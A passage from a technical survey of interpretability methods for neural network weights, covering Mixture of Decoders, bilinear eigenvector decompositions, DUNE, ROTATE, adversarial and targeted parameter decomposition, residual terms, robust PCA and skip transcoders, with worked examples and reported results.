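Another way to improve fidelity is to keep few parts active but make each one more powerful. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* with a layer they call a Mixture of Decoders. They argue that transcoders lose accuracy because each active unit can write in only one direction. With 32 active units, the output has to lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, whatever the original MLP could produce.

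A Mixture of Decoders replaces these units with "experts", each of which applies a whole matrix. It first computes a set of hidden activations z, as an ordinary MLP does, and multiplies them by a shared matrix D. Each expert n then rescales the result with its own vector cₙ:

output = a₁(c₁ ∘ Dz) + a₂(c₂ ∘ Dz) + …

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, and the strengths a are zero for all but K experts. Suppose Dz = (3, −1). An expert with c = (1, 0.5) produces (3, −0.5), while one with c = (0.2, 1) produces (0.6, −1). Rescaling by a c with no zeros can't lower the rank of D, so every such expert has a matrix of the same rank as D. Each additional expert also takes little storage, because it needs only its own vector c and a second vector that determines when it is active.

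Oldfield and colleagues compared the Mixture of Decoders with transcoders of about the same size on four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. It had a lower cross-entropy loss at every number of active units they tried, and its loss barely changed as that number fell. Its error in reproducing the MLP's output was up to ten times smaller.

By their measures, this did little to reduce interpretability. Across 34 tasks, single experts predicted labels such as the topic of a news article about as well as transcoder units did. They also strengthened 100 experts one at a time and had two language models judge the resulting text. The experts were about as good as transcoder units at producing a shared theme while keeping the text fluent.

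These tests show when an expert is active and roughly how it changes the text, but they don't show whether anyone can follow its computation, which the design makes difficult. In GPT-2, each expert's matrix has about 2.36 million weights. All of the hidden units can be active at once, and they have the same mixed meanings as neurons in an ordinary MLP. Experts differ only in a list of 768 scaling factors. Most of the computation happens in the shared dense matrices, which the method doesn't explain.

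One of the K experts also tends to be active on nearly every token and handles what all inputs have in common. Oldfield and colleagues can train the layer without such an expert, but accuracy drops slightly.

A Mixture of Decoders is a new layer trained to imitate one in the target model, so its experts don't add up to the original weight matrices. For GPT-2, the new layer has about eight times as many parameters as the original. A rank-one component has one read direction and one write direction for a researcher to examine. An expert may be just as easy to label, but the label covers a matrix with hundreds of each.

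## What does it cost to make each component serve one class?

In image classifiers and in tests on single neurons, making each component serve one class has reduced accuracy little or not at all. But it requires more components and risks inventing classes that the network doesn't use.

### One matrix per digit

Image classifiers are the simplest case because their classes are explicit. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, trained small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, using bilinear layers in place of ordinary MLPs. For each neuron, a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them, with no ReLU or similar function:

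activation of neuron a = (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x)

A digit's score is a weighted sum of these activations, so it contains only products of pairs of inputs. The coefficients of these products fit into one symmetric matrix Q for each digit:

score = xᵀQx

The eigenvectors e of this matrix are perpendicular and have length one. With their eigenvalues λ, they split the score into separate terms:

score = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

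For example, if a digit's score is x₁x₂, then Q = [0 ½; ½ 0], its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the two terms are ¼(x₁ + x₂)² and −¼(x₁ − x₂)². Each eigenvector acts as a component that measures how well the image matches one pattern, then raises or lowers the score of one digit.

The full set of eigenvectors reproduces the scores exactly. These networks had 300 dimensions, so each digit had up to 300 eigenvectors, but most of the eigenvalues were close to zero. Keeping only the eigenvectors with the ten largest eigenvalues per digit, counting both positive and negative ones, lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The later *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports a drop of only 0.01% with a handful of eigenvectors per digit. However, accuracy changes only when a different digit gets the highest score, so the scores themselves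 may have changed much more.

Each eigenvector affects the score of only one digit, but other digits can activate it. For the digit 1, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels this mistake. A researcher who looked at only one of these eigenvectors would misunderstand how the network recognises a 1.

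One-class components aren't necessarily local either. In the first paper, many eigenvectors looked like a whole digit (0, 2, 3 and 6), while others emphasised certain parts (4 and 5). In the later paper, the top two eigenvectors for 5 detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom segment. On images of clothing, the eigenvectors mostly detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. A whole-digit pattern is easy to label but doesn't show which strokes the network relies on.

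The square in the formula creates another ambiguity by making an eigenvector respond equally to a pattern and its opposite. The positive part of one eigenvector for the digit 1 seems to respond to 1s with one slant, and the negative part to 1s with another. Pearce and colleagues expect more of this mixing in language models, where any one input contains only a few of the possible features.

Training also affects how readable the eigenvectors are. Adding random noise to each layer's inputs removed large, meaningless values near the edges of the patterns and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well, which keeps the weights small, made the patterns smoother and brought accuracy back to about its original level. Together, the two changes produced cleaner patterns with little or no loss of accuracy, but using them requires control over how the network is trained.

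The number of components becomes a problem in deeper networks. With two layers, each second-layer eigenvector has its own set of first-layer eigenvectors, so there can be up to 10 × 300 × 300 = 900,000 first-layer eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues concede that this exponential growth makes the full decomposition unlikely to be useful for very large models. Giving each digit its own matrix also means describing a shared stroke once for every digit that uses it. In the autoencoder experiment described earlier, the shortest description used pen strokes that several digits could share.

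### Class purity in a tensor network

Each bilinear eigenvector belongs to a class by construction. Hamreras and colleagues tested whether components in the layer they split into a chain of smaller arrays would come to serve one class when nothing encouraged them to. They varied the number of internal channels from 10 to 32 and found no clear link between the number of channels and class purity, which averaged 0.83 at 32 channels. Accuracy stayed near 98% throughout.

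This is weak evidence that purity doesn't reduce accuracy. With 32 channels, the arrays can represent any matrix of the layer's size, and even ten channels were enough for MNIST, so the experiment never reached the point where accuracy would suffer. Results also varied too much across the five training runs at each size to rule out a modest effect. An ordinary layer with 32 units had higher purity (0.93) and about the same accuracy, so splitting the layer into arrays doesn't explain the selectivity.

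Class purity covers only extreme activations, so Hamreras and colleagues also computed each channel's average activation for every digit. They counted a channel as responding to a digit if that average was more than one standard deviation from the channel's mean across digits. None of the 32 channels in an example network responded to only one digit. With a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, about half of the channels that still responded to any digit were one-class. At 2 standard deviations all of them were, but only 8 to 17 channels still responded at all. Whether a channel counts as one-class therefore depends on how large a response to other classes we ignore.

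### Splitting a neuron without changing its output

If a neuron responds to several concepts, we can split it into one part per concept and still keep the network's output exactly the same. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do this in four steps:

1. Collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each of these inputs, multiply every incoming weight by the activation it reads. This gives each connection's contribution to the neuron.
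3. Group the inputs by their pattern of contributions. Each group stands for one concept, and the clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups.
4. Create a subunit for each group and divide the neuron's incoming weights among them. If a connection matters much more for some groups than for the rest, only their subunits share its weight. Otherwise all subunits get an equal share.

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 4, 3 and 2. The first connection matters for images of dogs, the second for violins, and the third for both. The dog subunit gets the weights (4, 0, 1) and the violin subunit gets (0, 3, 1). On a dog image with activations (1, 0, 1), the subunits output 5 and 1, which add up to the original neuron's 6.

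The subunits' outputs must be added before any nonlinear function is applied. If they are 5 and −3, the original neuron computes ReLU(5 − 3) = 2, but applying the ReLU to each subunit first would give 5 + 0 = 5. DUNE therefore adds the outputs and then applies the original function. This keeps the result exact, but the next layer receives the same mixed neuron. The split explains what activates the neuron, but not how later layers tell a dog from a violin.

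The main test used DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and split its final representation into about eight times as many units. Image similarity measures how similar the model's own representations are for the images that most activate a unit. Predictability is the correlation between a unit's activation and a prediction of that activation from a single concept. Both are multiplied by 100, and higher is better.

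| Units | Image similarity | Predictability | Variance captured | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Neurons split at random | 35.7 | 13.4 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% | 84.3% |

Perfect reconstruction proves little here, as with the exact decompositions described earlier. The comparison with random splitting is more informative because it shows that having more units doesn't by itself make them coherent, so the contribution patterns must contain information about concepts.

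Image similarity alone can also be a misleading measure. When Bağcı and colleagues used the averages of clustered activations as units, similarity rose to 80, but predictability fell to 26. The clusters came from the same representation that the similarity score uses, which gave these units an unfair advantage on that score.

Bağcı and colleagues found some causal evidence in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, by trying to remove one object, such as a cake, from its captions. Switching off the relevant subunits removed the object from 54% of captions and kept 67% of the other objects. A sparse autoencoder at its best setting removed the object from 53% of captions and kept 60% of the other objects.

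DUNE's advantage doesn't hold in every model. In ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional image model, DUNE raised predictability only from 18.2 to 18.5, while the best autoencoder reached 33.0. In Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, DUNE left the next-token predictions essentially unchanged, but some autoencoders had more coherent units. When only strong activations were counted, DUNE scored 38% on intruder detection, compared with 43% for an autoencoder that captured 94% of the variance.

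DUNE also gives up per-input sparsity. Its subunits have no threshold, so most of them have a nonzero activation on every input. It splits each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons can represent the same concept. Pruning these duplicates would shorten the description, but the output would no longer be exact.

### Peaked vocabulary patterns

In a language model, a class can be a group of related tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) looks for such groups in a neuron's weights without running the model on any text. Its method, ROTATE, multiplies a neuron's weight vector by the matrix that converts activations into token scores. If the vector stands for a single concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to average.

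Kurtosis measures how peaked the scores are. It is the average fourth power of each score's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a vector that scores one token in 100 as 1 and the rest as 0 has a kurtosis of about 98. To check that kurtosis is a useful signal, Avrahamy and colleagues measured the kurtosis of neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median was at the 90th percentile of randomly chosen neurons in one language model and at the 95th in another.

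ROTATE starts from the neuron's weight vector w and rotates it to a new vector v that maximises

λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) − (1 − cosine similarity of v and w)

The first term rewards a peaked pattern and the second penalises moving away from the original neuron. Without the second term, the search could end at any peaked direction, even one unrelated to the neuron. ROTATE then ignores the tokens that stood out and repeats the search. It does this 50 times, so one weight vector becomes 50 "vocabulary channels".

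Unlike DUNE's subunits, the channels only approximate the original vector. Together, they reconstruct it with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and more than 70% of its length. At exactly these limits, the relative error would be 0.40, or 0.31 after correcting the length.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B:

- For each channel, a language model wrote a description, 40 texts that matched it and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly. Depending on the layer, 46–71% of channels passed, compared with 33–49% of features from sparse autoencoders and 17–25% for a random baseline.
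- A language model saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to choose the right channel description from five. It was correct 49–60% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. For autoencoder features, it was correct 36–49% of the time.
- They removed one channel from the vector that a neuron writes, then had the model turn the vector into words. The channel's own tokens became 87–90% less frequent, while the tokens of the neuron's other channels became 14–24% more frequent on average.

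The third test is the best evidence that the channels are separate, although the effect on other channels varied widely. But all three tests concern individual neurons, so none measures how much worse the model would predict text if channels replaced all its neurons. ROTATE also assumes that a concept corresponds to a small set of tokens. This assumption suits neurons that promote particular words better than neurons in early layers, and the method's gains were indeed largest in the middle and late layers.

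### Rank-one components with several purposes

Rank-one components are simple in form, but one of them can still combine unrelated computations. Consider two components that write to the same output but read different inputs:

[1 0; 0 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [1 1; 0 0]

The sum is also rank one, so a single merged component can do both jobs if the two inputs are never active together. As in the network with 64 small circuits, adversarial parameter decomposition's importance penalty alone doesn't discourage this merging.

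Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added the frequency penalty. Let s be a component's total importance over a batch of text, which equals the number of tokens it matters for if every score is either 0 or 1. Apart from a constant factor, the two penalties for that component are:

importance penalty = s

frequency penalty = s × log₂(1 + s)

Suppose one component matters on 8,000 tokens, and we could split it into eight components that matter on 1,000 different tokens each:

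| | One component | Eight components |
|---|---|---|
| Importance penalty | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Frequency penalty | 8,000 × log₂(8,001) ≈ 103,700 | 8 × 1,000 × log₂(1,001) ≈ 79,700 |

The split lowers only the frequency penalty. In the published decomposition, that penalty has half the weight of the importance penalty, so the split lowers the combined penalty by 20%, from about 59,900 to 47,900.

Splitting is worthwhile only if the new components matter on mostly different tokens. If all eight mattered on all 8,000 tokens, both penalties would be eight times as high as for the single component. A split into two equally frequent components stops being worthwhile once they overlap on about 500 of the 8,000 tokens.

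There is also little pressure to split rare components. The published decomposition used batches of 32,768 tokens, and if a component matters on at most one token per batch, splitting its tokens among several components doesn't lower the penalty.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best one. They report that too small a coefficient tends to give fewer components, with purposes that are more mixed. Even with the penalty, some components seemed to have two purposes.

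Some of these cases may be impossible to split. If two kinds of input point in exactly opposite directions, a component of a single weight matrix that reads 2 on one reads −2 on the other. Splitting its read vector therefore cannot produce a component that responds to only one of them, although a later nonlinear function can treat the two inputs differently.

### When splitting invents categories

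More selective components aren't always closer to the network's computation. Feature splitting, for example, could replace a component for dogs with one for each breed. This is useful if the network treats the breeds differently, but otherwise the extra categories exist only in the explanation.

Selectivity scores may keep rising as units get narrower, so they can't be used to decide when to stop splitting neurons. When Bağcı and colleagues went from about four to eight to sixteen subunits per neuron in DINOv2, image similarity rose from 62.7 to 64.9 to 66.8, and predictability from 28.6 to 34.1 to 36.2. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups for each neuron, but they adjusted its settings to reach these totals, so the number of subunits is partly a choice and not simply a count of the neuron's concepts.

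Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case, analogous to a transcoder with one unit per training example. For each training input, we could create a component that gives the target model's exact output on that input, and mark it as unimportant on all others. One further component would make the components sum to the original weights. This decomposition would have perfect fidelity to the weights, and to the training outputs when only the important component is active, but we could build it without examining how the target model works.

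Their ablation test, which uses random and adversarial masks, guards against this. Take the 2×2 identity matrix and add a third component that copies only inputs along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The third component alone is enough for such an input, so an explanation could list one component instead of two. But if the original two components are also on, the output is twice as large as it should be, so the added component fails the test.

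The previous section's experiments, which varied the number of available components, support this argument. The number of components in use, per-input sparsity and reconstruction all barely changed, so the method left the extra capacity unused. Bushnaq and colleagues say they saw the same pattern in every other model they decomposed, including toy models with known components.

This protection is limited by the strength of the ablation test, which the published decomposition only partly passes. When an adversary searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant components for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the target model was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so some combinations still destroy the model's predictions. Requiring complete robustness could be too strict, since an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference that hardly matter in normal use.

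A stable count is also not proof that the categories come from the network rather than from the training objective. The experiments varied the number of available components but not the objective, and a smaller frequency penalty in that objective tends to leave fewer, broader components. Researchers could vary the penalty and check which components keep both their triggers and their effects.

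## What do residual and auxiliary terms add back?

A residual term adds back everything the components miss, so the components and the residual sum exactly to the original weights. This is true however badly the components fit, so researchers also have to limit what the residual contributes. Other auxiliary terms, such as a dense linear path beside a transcoder, recover only part of the lost accuracy. What the residual and auxiliary terms recover usually remains unexplained.

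### The Delta component

In adversarial parameter decomposition, the residual term of a weight matrix is its Delta component:

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

Adding the components back to Δ always gives W. If every component is zero, Δ equals W and the sum is still exact, but the decomposition explains nothing.

In the earlier 2×2 example, the best two local components keep the diagonal of the matrix, and the residual holds the rest:

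[3 1; 1 3] = [3 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3] + [0 1; 1 0]

The residual holds 10% of the squared weight, but dropping it has a larger effect on the output than that figure suggests:

| Input | Output with the residual | Output without it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (3, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (3, −3) |

The output shrinks by a quarter for one input and grows by half for the other. The residual adds each feature to the other feature's class, so it strengthens the output when the features' signs match and weakens it when they differ.

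### Limiting the residual by size or by effect

Bushnaq and colleagues limit the residual by penalising its size through the weight-error term in their total loss. By the end of training, the mean squared entry of the Delta components was 0.0000024, or a typical entry of about 0.0015. The penalty still made up 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6, because its coefficient is 10 million. They report that the exact coefficient matters little, and advise raising it by factors of ten until the components alone reproduce the model's output almost perfectly, as they do in the language model.

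The other way is to require that the model's output survive the residual's removal. During training, each matrix becomes

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ Δ

where each m is a mask of the kind described earlier. The Delta component's importance is fixed at zero, so the adversary can turn it down by any amount on any input. If the output depends on something in Δ, the loss rises, which pushes training to move that computation into the ordinary components.

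In theory, the removal test is enough by itself, but Bushnaq and colleagues add the size penalty because their reconstruction losses are imperfect in practice. A Delta component can also have a rank above one, so it could hold a much more complicated computation than an ordinary component.

The two limits can favour different decompositions. Suppose the classifier in the example turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. For an input (x₁, x₂), the original difference is 2(x₁ − x₂). Keeping only [3 0; 0 3] changes it to 3(x₁ − x₂), which makes the classifier overconfident. Keeping only [2 0; 0 2], the shrunken matrix from the L1 example, preserves the difference. Its residual, [1 1; 1 1], holds 20% of the squared weight, but we can drop it without changing any probability because it adds the same amount to both scores. The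 removal test therefore favours [2 0; 0 2], even though the size penalty favours [3 0; 0 3].

Some methods use neither limit. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) ties each component to a feature of the model's activations and trains the components to match the matrix's output, with an average of 32 active per token. The components need not add up to the weights. Cao and colleagues found that adding the size penalty and the ablation losses to a transcoder generally made it worse, and that the effects in adversarial parameter decomposition were mixed.

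On intruder detection, Cao and colleagues' components scored 62% in Gemma-2-2B and 57% in Qwen-3-8B. Those from adversarial parameter decomposition scored 20% and 22%, about the level of guessing. This suggests that components can be readable without adding up to the weights, but the test covered one matrix per model. Cao and colleagues also used the same main loss coefficients for adversarial parameter decomposition in every model, although Bushnaq and colleagues say several of them usually need adjusting for a new model.

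Cao and colleagues' method leaves out the residual, which is everything the components miss. The residual stays in the edited model because they subtract the chosen components from the original matrix.

### Explaining only some inputs

Targeted parameter decomposition relies much more heavily on the residual. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the computations that matter for a chosen set of inputs, called the target data. Everything else stays in the Delta components, which can have full rank and are not penalized for size.

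A simpler approach is to run an ordinary decomposition on the target data alone, as in the two-sentence experiment from *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The trouble is that the target data don't determine what the components do on other inputs. Suppose the only target input for W = [3 1; 1 3] is (1, 0), whose output is (3, 1). The rank-one component

[3 3c; 1 c]

gives this output for any number c, because the input multiplies the second column by zero. But subtracting the component from W changes the output for the input (0, 1) from (1, 3) to (1 − 3c, 3 − c). We can remove the component without affecting that input only if c = 0, and nothing in the target data favours this value.

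Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on two streams of data, in equal amounts:

- On target data, the components have to reproduce the model's output by themselves. An adversary turns down the Delta components, and any components with low importance, by whatever amounts do the most damage.
- On other data, drawn from the model's original training text, the Delta components are always fully on. Each ordinary component gets a random mask between its importance and 1.

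The other data now determine c. If the component's mask is m, the output for the input (0, 1) is

(1, 3) − (1 − m)c × (3, 1)

This equals the original output for every mask only if c = 0. The optimiser could instead mark the component as important on this input, but the importance penalty applies to both streams and has twice the weight on the other data. A computation that never occurs on target data adds the least to the loss when it is placed in the Delta component, because that component has no importance penalty.

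This makes the problem much smaller. In the toy model with 100 functions, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three functions and found exactly three components in the first matrix. Five available components per matrix were enough, compared with at least 100 for the full decomposition, and training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

The components still depend on the target data. In the toy model with an inserted 2×2 identity matrix, the method recovered only the part of the matrix that copies the target feature's direction when it targeted one feature, but recovered the whole matrix when it targeted three.

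### Extracting the parts that process CSS

For a larger test, Vigouroux and Sharkey used the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed in full. Their target data was CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. They removed the comments so that the components wouldn't have to process ordinary English.

| | Full decomposition | CSS decomposition |
|---|---|---|
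| Components available | 38,912 | 6,584 |
| Components in use | 9,972 | 1,638 |
| Average active per token | 205 | 90 |
| Training steps | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Computation | 100% | about 7% |

The KL divergence from the target model under adversarial masks was 0.45. Vigouroux and Sharkey say this matches or exceeds the accuracy of the full decomposition, although CSS may be easier to reproduce than varied text.

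They then built a model from the 1,638 components alone, without Delta. Its KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other kind of text they tried. It tended to predict "the" repeatedly on English and "count" on Python. The components are much better at CSS than at anything else they tested, but a divergence of 0.6 is still large, because it means the typical probability of the tokens the original model expects is about 45% lower (e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55).

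Removing the model's ability to write CSS is harder than extracting it, because many of the 1,638 components also matter for other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey searched for components that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere, and inspected them by hand. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number, another predicts a hyphen after a CSS keyword, and a third is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing any one of the three worsened predictions on CSS and left those on other languages unchanged. Since these examples come from a shortlist of specialised components, they don't show how many of the 1,638 could be removed without affecting other languages.

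### Editing two import statements

Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed a 12-layer model using only two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model had memorised the usual abbreviations for these Python libraries, "np" and "pd". The method found 248 components, some of which mattered for only one prompt. Removing the components specific to a prompt stopped the model from completing it, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01.

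They then took two pairs of components, each with one that reads "numpy" and one that reads "pandas", swapped the write directions within each pair, and adjusted their strength. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of ordinary code. On most other text, the KL divergence was below 0.1. This is better evidence than the deletions, because training never optimised the components to work after a swap. But they tried only these two pairs, and they acknowledge that short memorised sequences are an easy case.

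A comparison decomposition used the same two prompts, but no other data and no Delta components. Its components also reproduced the correct completions, but removing any of them had large side effects on other text, as we would expect from the example with the arbitrary number c. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the residual, because this run also left out the other data. The two effects are hard to separate, since without a residual a few hundred components would have to reproduce everything the model does.

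A narrow target also makes the components coarser. In the four-layer model, the method used 77 components for the two prompts, while the full decomposition has 1,708 components active on them. If two components of a matrix always act together at the same strengths on the target data, a single rank-one component can replace both. The shorter list therefore comes partly from merging separate computations.

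The merged components are fairly reproducible, though. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model separately for each prompt, 69 of the 77 components had a close match in at least one of the new decompositions. Of these, 32 matched components from both prompts, 18 only numpy components and 19 only pandas components.

### When is there only one way to split a matrix?

There are usually many ways to divide a matrix into a structured part and a remainder. Robust principal component analysis is a well-understood exception. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, start with a matrix M that is the sum of a low-rank matrix L and a sparse matrix S. In surveillance video, for example, with each frame stored as a column, L would be the fixed background and S the people moving in front of it. To recover the two parts, they minimise

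‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M

The nuclear norm ‖L‖* is the sum of L's singular values, and minimizing it favours a low rank. The term ‖S‖₁ is the L1 penalty from earlier, which favours zeros. You don't need to know the rank of L or the positions of S's nonzero entries in advance.

Candès and colleagues prove that, for an n×n matrix and λ = 1/√n, this recovers both parts exactly with a probability of at least 1 − c/n¹⁰, where c is a constant. The theorem has three conditions:

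- L's singular vectors must be spread over many rows and columns, a property called incoherence. A matrix with a single 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere is both low-rank and sparse, so no method could tell which part it belongs to.
- S's nonzero entries must be in random positions. If they all fell in one column, they could cancel that column of L and destroy the information in it.
- L's rank can be at most a constant times n/(μ log² n), where μ is larger for more concentrated singular vectors. S can have nonzero values in at most a fixed fraction of its entries.

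*Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (2009) explains geometrically when a matrix splits uniquely into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S. It compares the set of small changes to L that keep its rank the same, to a first approximation, with the set of small changes to S that keep its zeros in place. If a nonzero change belongs to both sets, we can add it to L and subtract it from S, and the result is still a valid split. If we know both sets, the split is unique exactly when zero is the only change they share.

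The 2×2 example fails this test. For any nonzero number a,

[3 1; 1 3] = [a 1; 1 1/a] + [3 − a 0; 0 3 − 1/a]

The left-hand part always has rank one, and the right-hand part is always diagonal. With a = 1, the split is [1 1; 1 1] + [2 0; 0 2]. With a = 3, the diagonal part has only one nonzero entry.

For this matrix, minimising the formula above with λ = 1/√2 always gives a = 1, where the value is 4.83, compared with 5.22 at a = 3. If someone had built the matrix from the parts with a = 3, this answer would be wrong. An optimiser may therefore return the same split every time because of the objective it minimises, not because the matrix was built that way.

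The theorem doesn't cover the Delta component, which needn't be sparse or low-rank. Parameter decomposition also allows more components than the matrix's rank, so the weights alone can't determine the split. The ablation tests and the choice of data must provide the remaining constraints, which is why targeted parameter decomposition finds different components for different target data.

*Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* (2025) describes a method that compresses language models by splitting their weights into low-rank and sparse parts. Its theory concerns random matrices, and the paper notes that trained weights have much more structure. If several splits are equally good, any of them will do for compression because they all save memory, but the choice matters for interpretability because each split gives a different account of what the components do.

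### A linear path beside a transcoder

Skip transcoders add a dense matrix to a transcoder instead of to a sum of weight components. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, approximate an MLP by

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

TopK keeps the k most active units and sets the others to zero. The skip path, W_skip x, eases the rank limit that Oldfield and colleagues describe by adding a high-rank linear map on every input. The sparse units then need to reconstruct only the part of the output that this map does not capture.

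They replaced MLPs with skip transcoders, ordinary transcoders and sparse autoencoders, and measured the percentage increase in cross-entropy loss:

| Model | Active units | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
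| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

The skip path removed 41% of the transcoder's loss increase when 32 units were active and 60% when 64 were. Only these two comparisons isolate the effect of the skip path, and both come from one small model. The ordinary transcoder did worse with more active units, which is odd and suggests that its training was uneven.

The skip transcoder's units were no harder to describe than the ordinary transcoder's. Paulo and colleagues had a language model predict from written descriptions which passages would activate each unit. In Pythia-160M with 32 active units, accuracy was 79% for the ordinary transcoder and 81% for the skip transcoder. But this test covers only the sparse units, so any computation that moves into W_skip no longer counts against the interpretability score, even though nobody has interpreted it. Paulo and colleagues leave analysis of the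 skip path to future work and suggest the SVD might help.

The skip path can also change what a unit appears to mean. Take the function x + ReLU(x) from the earlier toy model, which equals 2x for positive x and x for negative x. Two decompositions with a single ReLU unit are exact:

x + ReLU(x)

2x + ReLU(−x)

The unit is active on positive inputs when the skip path is x and on negative inputs when the skip path is 2x, although the function is the same. A researcher who labelled only the unit would give it opposite descriptions in the two cases, so the label is incomplete without the skip path.

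Other auxiliary terms differ in how much they leave unexplained. In a Mixture of Decoders, the expert that is active on nearly every token plays a similar role to the skip path, and its matrix is just as dense. The next-token table in Gao and colleagues' sparse models is also dense, but it is easy to read. Refitting the surviving weights recovers some accuracy without adding a new term to interpret, but it can't restore a computation that the remaining connections can't express.

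## Can a residual term hide the part that matters?

A residual term can hide an important computation even when it is small and the decomposition sums exactly to the original weights. Any set of components sums exactly once we add the leftover, and a misleading decomposition can make the residual zero by storing the leftover in an ordinary component. A better test removes the leftover in many different ways. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues passes mild versions of this test but fails severe ones. Even a perfect result could miss a mechanism that has a working backup, because the backup can take over when the mechanism is removed.

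### A lookup table that sums exactly

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with the extreme case mentioned earlier, a lookup table with one invented component per training input and a last component that makes them all sum to the original weights. The last component is never important, but it still counts as an ordinary component, so the Delta component and the penalty on its size are both zero.

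A network with a single weight shows which losses this satisfies. Suppose it computes y = 2x and has three training inputs. The lookup table gives each input its own component of 2 and balances the sum with a leftover of −4:

2 = 2 + 2 + 2 − 4

The sensible decomposition is a single component of 2 that matters on all three inputs. If every importance score is 0 or 1, the two compare as follows:

| | Lookup table | Single component |
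|---|---|---|
| Error in the summed weights | 0 | 0 |
| Importance penalty | 3 | 3 |
| Frequency penalty | 3 | 6 |
| Error with only the important component on | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error in the weight, random masks | 2 | 0 |
| Largest error in the weight, adversarial masks | 4 | 0 |

The first four rows give no reason to reject the lookup table. The frequency penalty even favours it, because each of its components matters on only one input. The difference appears only when the masks vary. On the first input, the first component has to stay fully on, but the masks a, b and c of the other components can take any value from 0 to 1. The weight is then

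2 + 2a + 2b − 4c

which ranges from −2 to 6. Switching off all the unimportant components together gives exactly 2, so that simpler test misses the problem.

Bushnaq and colleagues want the stricter test because it lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains input A and another explains input B, switching on both sets should still give the right output on both inputs. In the lookup table, switching on the first two components gives a weight of 4, which doubles both outputs. If explanations of single inputs pass the test, researchers could in principle combine them to explain a narrow task, such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model.

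### How robust is the published decomposition?

Removing the Delta components of the published decomposition raises the average loss on ordinary text by only about 0.01 nats, so they seem to contain little that matters there. But a component could be important to a rare computation and still barely affect the average. If removing it raised the loss by 10 nats on one token in a thousand and had no effect on the rest, the average loss would rise by just 0.01 nats.

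On any one input, there is also a second kind of leftover: the ordinary components that the method marks as unimportant. An average token has nearly 9,800 of these. Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary search for the most harmful way to turn them down, along with the Delta components, on 128 sequences of 512 tokens:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
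| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model's text is still partly coherent. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8 nats, so after 160 steps the model is confidently wrong. A longer search might find worse masks. The adversary used in training takes only three steps per batch, but it keeps its progress between batches.

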